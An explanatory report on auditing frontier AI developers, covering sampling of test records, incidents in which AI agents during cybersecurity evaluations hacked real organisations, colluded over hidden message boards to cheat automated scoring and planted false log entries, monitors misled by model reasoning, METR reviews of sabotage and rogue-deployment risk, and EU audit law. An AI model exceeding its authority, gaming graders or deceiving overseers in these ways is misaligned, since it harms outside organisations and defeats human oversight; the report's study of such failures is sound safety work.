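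Nobody can read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has produced misleading groups. The teams therefore tried their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's records, where casual and creative writing is less common. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted the tool's output.

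The company also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, when a description explained how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why. These changes are sensible for a public release but would leave a serious gap in a safety audit, since a new way around the safeguards is one of the hazards an auditor would most like to find. The pilot included no business customers on the Team or Enterprise plans and no use through Anthropic's programming interface. The studies had independent questions and conclusions but fell well short of independent verification, because Anthropic drew the samples, used its own model to read them and had its staff review the results.

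### Incidents that Anthropic found in its own test records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

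The tests relied on a false assumption that the test environment had no internet access. Anthropic had told Claude this in its instructions, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, knew it was wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, and when people searched for it, they found all three incidents within a day.

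A small random sample would probably have missed the six runs. They make up about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 total, so an auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of drawing at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have needed about 55,000. When a search takes as little effort as this one, checking every record is clearly better than sampling.

The full review was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed because the AI agent used to find relevant runs had produced an incomplete list. These runs contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026. In July, the company had said that the earliest incidents were from April. Incomplete lists are a long-standing problem with sampling frames, and Anthropic discovered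 this one only because an outsider was about to look at the records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. According to its September assessment (Anthropic, 2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for closer reading. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. The first scan would also have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access.

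Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had seen milder forms of both underlying tendencies, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness, and had described them in earlier reports. But it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. The hazard combined a known weakness in the models with a false belief that the test environment was sealed. An auditor who checked the reported test results would have had no reason to question that belief, because the results did not cover whether the environment was sealed.

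These cases also reverse the usual worry about evaluation awareness. The models were being tested, but the systems they attacked were real, and in two of the first three incidents the model took those systems to be simulated for most of the run. A model that treats tests differently from real work can therefore do harm by mistaking either one for the other.

The models' beliefs are less clear. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, largely because Claude had written that its surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers had rerun parts of the record for one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in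 ways that justified continuing, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account.

Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read the chain of thought after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the same account, the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A record of what a model did is more reliable than its explanation, but an auditor needs both to understand why the model acted as it did.

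Evaluation awareness also complicates attempts to reproduce the behaviour. In a simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these figures mean for real use. The four real incidents also each arose in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, far longer than the single replies that OpenAI replayed from ChatGPT.

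### A rate measured under chosen conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour within days. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A second independent tester reported further cases on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

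Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This is the rate under AISI's test conditions, not the chance that an AI agent will attack someone in ordinary use. AISI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI says that these versions of the models are not commercially available. The interval accounts for chance variation between runs of this test, but not for the differences between the test and ordinary use.

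Even within the test, the figure combines very different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the overall rate would have been higher without any change in the models.

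The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 122 runs as independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

The discovery is still important. AISI had not expected behaviour of this kind or severity, and had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way without specific prompting. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, assuming they would not use it against people outside the test. That trade-off had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and AISI admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. One occurrence was enough to refute the assumption, but estimating how often the same thing would happen in other settings would require records from those settings.

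### What the logs of the Hugging Face attack showed

OpenAI's incident was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August studying about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request.

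OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to share messages, which OpenAI had assumed they could not do, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

A modest random sample could have exposed the communication if someone had read it in time. If there were 30,000 agents, the 1,200 made up 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 records would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. Many of the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the others. By contrast, sampling had little chance of finding Anthropic's six runs in 141,006.

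Individual records would have given a poor idea of what the agents were doing together. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, which would look like incompetence in a single agent's record. METR needed the shared messages to see that one agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents whose records the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent, directly or through others. A search of this kind should probably sample whole groups of agents with all their communications, as long as somebody knows which agents form a group.

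At least 96 of the 1,300 records, or about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries METR found were small and obvious, and in the cases it examined the agents meant to fool the scoring software, not human investigators. But METR could not rule out more skilful falsification. Unlike an oil platform, an AI agent with enough access may be able to alter the evidence that an auditor will sample.

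The records were so long that METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The first version of its findings was based on less complete data. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied more records, and METR considerably expanded and revised its account. METR eventually verified that it had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity, although a small part was still missing.

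Someone might have discovered earlier that the agents could communicate. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, at least five weeks before the attack. OpenAI put that period outside the scope of the investigation, so METR did not establish how common the practice was or how many training records someone would have had to read to notice it.

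## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety evaluations

METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave its researchers access, and it studied only the dates OpenAI had chosen. Most outside reviews of AI developers work in a similar way. The developer decides what to share, the reviewer asks about the rest, and the two agree on what to publish. METR has reviewed several developers' safety claims since 2025 on varying terms, so what its reviewers found out can be compared with what they had to take on trust.

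### Questions that only the developer can answer

An evaluator with access only to a finished model can measure its test performance but may not know whether the score is misleading, for example because the model was trained on the same questions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

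Suppose a reviewer's conclusion depends on 100 assumptions, ten of which are false. The developer knows that five of these are false and says so on the reviewer's checklist, but is sincerely mistaken about the other five. The reviewer is left with 95 assumptions, five of them false, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%. Asking again won't help, because the developer doesn't know that the remaining five are false. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly believed that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access. If a reviewer had asked about this, the company would have given an honest but wrong answer.

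METR used a similar checklist when it examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' alignment, and the evidence behind an internal decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was. METR then asked for more detail, partly in interviews with staff. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published its questions but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

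Anthropic had listed nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and had argued that each was unlikely. METR rated the argument for each one. It also rated the inference from low risk on all nine to low risk of sabotage overall, which is the step that matters most for an unmodelled hazard. METR thought the evidence and reasoning for this inference were sufficient. Its explicit opinion on whether the operator's list is complete is welcome, since few auditors in other industries give one, but no sample of test results could confirm it.

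METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that a misaligned model might not need to write down its aims, because the harmful part of its reasoning could be "instinctual", and the tests in Anthropic's report might not expose it. Anthropic had also thought that appearing weak in tests would rarely serve a model's purposes, but METR thought a model could gain from it, for example by getting a better opportunity for sabotage later. Despite these disagreements, METR agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

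An earlier draft of the review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version contains three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, which is a good reason to involve a reviewer before publication, although some of the issues in the final version were new. The numbers would be more informative if METR and Anthropic's internal critics had listed flaws independently, because the overlap between their lists would give a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many flaws both had missed. METR had the internal critique among its materials, so some of the issues it listed may have come from there.

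### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and then revised it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed, so readers can see how the revision affected METR's opinion.

METR was much more critical in May. In another report from February, Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model or any weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer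 as a "no" when summarising the results.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. By the time it accepted the conclusion, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after Anthropic prepared changes to the text. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would badly misjudge the quality of Anthropic's evidence. At Brumadinho, the auditors also had serious doubts about the evidence, but the certificate did not convey them.

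METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had considered what might happen if AI took over research completely, but not that AI could speed up AI research substantially before then, which could also be dangerous. Six months later METR reported that such an acceleration was under way at Anthropic. This is one of the better examples of an outside reviewer finding a hazard that was missing from the operator's argument and turned out to matter. AI researchers had worried about such an acceleration for years, so METR was recognizing the omission of a known hazard, as the offshore auditors did when they noticed that a job analysis had left out falls from height.

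### One review of four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR used this to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to grow within months.

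The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes confirmation and robustness among the main functions of outside assessment. It describes a confirmatory assessment as one in which the outsider examines the developer's own work, for instance by repeating some of its tests or reviewing its methods. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the developer's claims by other methods. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports were mostly confirmatory. For the four companies, METR also ran its own tests. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) mentions six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

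Repeating a developer's tests rarely reveals that a test is missing, so an outsider using different methods is more likely to find a hazard the developer didn't anticipate. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR also reported that the companies' monitoring systems caught much harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be fooled.

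METR was reassured partly because it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It learned of incidents from public reports, from what companies told it privately, and from its own tests. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about. Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so it could not have told METR about it for this assessment or for the March review of Opus 4.6. The incident makes the lack of reported cases less reassuring, though it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, which was about seeking lasting power.

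METR was unusually open about the project's terms. The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their unpublished information, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information.

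Letting companies withdraw without disclosure can bias a report about an industry. Suppose ten companies join a review, three of them have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw when they see that the assessment is going badly. The published report will cover eight companies, only one of which has the problem, so the rate will appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers can see which companies took part in METR's project but cannot tell whether any others started and then withdrew. METR offered this option to get companies to agree to a process that nobody had tried before, which may have been justified the first time.

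METR also admitted that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each decision may have been reasonable, but together they make the report more favourable to the companies. They may be especially harmful for unmodelled hazards, because an observation about a new kind of danger will often be weakly supported and of doubtful relevance until someone works out why it matters.

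### A doubling that the public cannot check

Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed of its research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company reaches it when AI makes two years of progress possible in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

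METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with its researchers. According to NDTV, METR called this "unprecedented access to internal data" about how a developer builds its AI. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

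The threshold is therefore near the middle of the range, and METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it looked as though the company already had, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR's assessment also covered a later period than Anthropic's report, whose information ended in mid-July, so the company could have been below the threshold in July and above it by October. However, METR also compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. According to NDTV, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

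Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into an index, and had reported in its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, that the index was rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9, partly because it could include more models. Infobae reports that METR attributed the difference to new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's figure. The two estimates are compatible, since 1.7 is inside that interval. But a sample of only released models would have left out the best evidence of how fast the company was moving in the autumn.

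METR cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. It added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Infobae reports that staff answering informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. The polls took little thought to answer, and a person who works faster on one task may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

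METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If the pace had exactly doubled, that guess would imply that the company would have moved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Readers cannot examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of it. According to Infobae, METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

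Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This danger is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would interest a competitor. The argument is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

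In October 2025 METR had been comfortable with Anthropic's redactions. They were small, Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR thought the missing details would have added little to public understanding. Where a redaction affected the argument, METR asked for a summary of what was missing, and Anthropic added one. The later redactions, however, removed much of the basis for the main finding.

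A second evaluator could check METR's estimate without making the evidence public. Anthropic would show the same data to another team, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, and that team would publish its own estimate. A second estimate of about 2 would give readers more reason to trust the result, while an estimate of 1.3 would show that the evidence allowed very different readings. The purpose would be to find out how much the answer depends on judgement, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat improved auditors' honesty.

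### How much confidence an audit can justify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit of an AI developer can establish. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Auditors at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the company's systems, decisions and risks as a whole.

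The best audits at the time reached Level 1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. Level 2 requires more access to unpublished information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they set it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's review of the four companies seems to have moved towards Level 2, because it covered how each company used AI internally, but it still depended heavily on information the companies supplied.

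The scale makes an audit easier to interpret, especially for readers who might take any outside review as proof of safety. But ruling out deception would not rule out a hazard the developer had not anticipated. Anthropic did not tell METR about the January 2026 incident because it did not know about it. Confirming that every employee was honest would not have helped an auditor find it. Finding such a hazard requires the broader search that the scale's higher levels also call for.

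Auditors can form a false impression of a company by examining only part of it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They want audits to cover hardware, digital systems (including those that only employees use) and how the company makes decisions. The choice of model is a particular problem, because test results from the newest public chatbot may be weak evidence about an older model that still runs in hospitals or an experimental one that writes the company's code. Developers usually put the most effort into the safety of their most visible product, so it is likely to behave better than the rest. METR avoided part of this bias by asking for each company's most capable internal models. That was sensible for its question about rogue agents, but a less capable model with wider permissions could sometimes do more damage.

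Auditors can also leave out whole kinds of risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered biological and chemical weapons as well as autonomy and automated research, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but had not done so. METR's list of publications includes reviews of two sections of the report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research, but none on weapons. This probably reflects METR's expertise. Other specialists could review the weapons section, but a good review of two sections is not necessarily evidence about the others.

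Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be free to define their own criteria and widen the scope when they notice a problem, instead of only checking tests the company has selected. They also recommend that findings state their conditions and expire when those no longer hold, because a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days. To protect confidential material, auditors would give full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary. A separate non-profit body would audit the auditors. It could examine METR's redacted evidence in private, which would help with the problem of the redactions.

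The paper's proposals would create much work for auditors, and several people who wrote it belong to organisations that carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and audits are hard to design without asking people who have done them. But the case for more auditing would be stronger if someone had measured how often audits at each level find planted or independently confirmed faults. The levels currently rank audits by how they are done, which may not reflect what they detect.

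### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. They can verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and "identify blind spots".

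An evaluator with the same access as an employee would be more likely to find an unmodelled hazard than one who receives selected documents. An employee can browse old test records, overhear an engineer complaining about a strange result, or ask whether a supposedly sealed system is really sealed. These are inefficient ways to check compliance, but they are more likely than prepared questions to reveal a hazard nobody has listed. However, evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions.

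Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it told reporters that the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out conditions for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, including that they have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies.

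Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large firms use Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. If Accenture's evaluators publish a damaging report about Claude, their colleagues may lose sales. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluation. It probably will, since consultants see Claude used in many settings that laboratory staff never visit, and this experience could help them find hazards. But readers will have reason to wonder whether favourable findings are reliable and whether unfavourable ones were left out.

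NDTV reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic was in talks with METR in September about METR joining the embedded evaluation at its own expense. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reports. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

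An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to return, and METR has acknowledged that this affected how it designed its review of the four companies. Pooled funding would remove the financial pressure but not the need for permission. METR also has less money than the partnership between Anthropic and Accenture. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. If most of the money for evaluation comes through such partnerships, the evaluators with the most staff may also have the most to lose from an unfavorable report.

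### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
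| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of these projects look for what OpenAI's own checks miss. METR will search for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and within the agreed run it can set its own priorities and design its own searches. Transluce will assess both the quality of OpenAI's tests and what they fail to cover. These searches are more open than most auditors in other industries have been able to make, but they are still limited to the parts of the company that OpenAI has agreed to open. METR had wanted to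 analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and to survey misalignment more broadly.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. It may publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, and it can report a refusal to attest. thezvi welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the projects fall far short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

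OpenAI describes the protocols as a balance between deep access, security, confidentiality and the evaluators' independence, and says they fulfil its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. Some limits are easy to justify, because a company that holds its users' private conversations cannot let every visitor search them freely, and informal remarks may be wrong.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object more strongly, saying the structure makes it easy for the company to conceal what it wants to. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them much more. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over improper sharing of information in an outside safety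 collaboration, and thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI is a reason for caution about their account, but they saw from the inside how the company dealt with evaluators.

Whatever the facts of those cases, employees may now be more reluctant to talk to an outsider. This could hinder the search for unmodelled hazards more than limiting evaluators to a short list of approved documents would, because staff sometimes know about a danger that the company has never written down, as the fitter at Longford did. OpenAI could reduce the problem by promising in writing that employees may discuss safety concerns with the evaluators without risking their jobs. The evaluators would still have to keep trade secrets confidential.

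## Audit duties in law for deployed algorithms and AI models

OpenAI could negotiate what its evaluators read and whom they interviewed because it had volunteered for the evaluation. A law can set these terms in advance. The European Union and New York City already require audits of some algorithms in use, and China has a national standard for testing AI services. All three leave the operator considerable influence, though at different points in the process.

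| | EU Digital Services Act | New York City's Local Law 144 | China's GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The platform | The employer | The standard requires no outside auditor |
| Who draws the sample | The auditor | The law's definition of the audit doesn't say | Whoever runs the assessment |
| Sample size | Up to the auditor, who must justify it | The definition doesn't say | Fixed minimums, such as 1,000 test questions |
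| Hazards outside the operator's own list | The auditor must ask whether the platform identified its risks properly | Auditors may look further, but need only test for bias by sex, race and ethnicity | The standard supplies its own list of 31 risks |

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year how its service could contribute to "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce those risks. It must also undergo and pay for an outside audit every year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes.

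The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform chooses the auditor, after checking that the firm is independent and knows the subject, but must not interfere with the sample. The auditor decides the sample's size and the sampling method, aims to represent the whole audit period, and justifies both choices in the report. If an algorithm shows different things to different groups of people, the auditor should, for example, sample from each group or state a margin of error. These sensible rules prevent the crudest bias, where the operator offers a list of its best-kept systems.

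The platform has more influence over the audit criteria. Before the audit starts, it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on them. Suppose a platform meets its benchmark of reviewing 90% of reports about illegal goods within a day. An auditor may think speed is the wrong measure because the reviewers overlook half of the illegal goods. Under the regulation, an auditor who considers the platform compliant by its own benchmarks but doubts those benchmarks should give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

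The regulation deals with hazards that the platform has left out better than most audit rules in other industries do. The auditor must examine how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to one country or language, and whether it did so appropriately. The auditor must also check whether the platform tested its assumptions with the people most affected. For comparison, the auditor may use other platforms' published reports and the work of academic researchers with special access to data. The regulation also suggests tests that gather information the platform has never documented, such as attempts to make an algorithm misbehave.

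Few of these tests are compulsory, however. The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, but has to test compliance directly, for example by experimenting with the algorithm, only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or decides that a test is necessary. A hazard that the platform did not model will not appear in its documents, so the auditor may have no reason for doubt. Requiring some tests even without suspicion would deal with this better, much as a few random checks protect an inspector who has misjudged where the risk lies.

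### What the European audits concluded

Of the 19 services audited in 2024, all but Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat's was fully positive, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

Conclusions on individual duties are much more favorable than the overall opinions. Auditors give a separate conclusion on each legal duty, and a single negative one makes the overall opinion negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average in the first round. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the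 first year to 6% in the second. If a platform has 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, its overall opinion will be negative about 95% of the time. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one lapse from one with twenty.

The fall from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that platforms learned which benchmarks were easiest to meet. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has some interest in the first explanation. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* gives another reason for caution. It compares eight platforms popular with influencers, all of which passed on the duty to let users disclose advertising, although their auditors appeared to understand the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour.

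In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency data, the figures that platforms publish about matters such as the content they remove. An auditor who cannot confirm these figures has a weak basis for judging the risk assessment that relies on them.

A few firms carry out most of the audits. In the first round, EY audited five of eight social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). If EY's standard method misses some kind of harm, it may miss it on all five platforms.

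The eighth platform, X, hired FTI Consulting, whose report was more critical. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that FTI gave negative opinions even on matters the Commission was still investigating, including X's assessment and reduction of systemic risks. This broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. X has since changed auditors, possibly for reasons unrelated to the report, but the law lets a platform replace an auditor it finds too strict, as polluting plants in Gujarat could. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor.

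FTI's opinions on X are evidence that an auditor will sometimes find a platform's handling of its risks inadequate. But the Commission was already investigating the same matters, so the opinions are not evidence that an auditor can find a harm nobody has thought of. Researchers could look for better examples by comparing the risks in each platform's assessment with those its auditor raised. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these documents, meant to make it easier to find patterns across companies and years.

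The Commission, which platforms neither choose nor pay, can also judge a risk assessment itself. In May 2026 it fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for failing to carry out an appropriate one. By late November it had made further preliminary findings, which Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises. According to these findings, Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. It had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. Temu can still respond to the findings. If they are correct, its written list of risks was partly sound, but it did not act on the list adequately.

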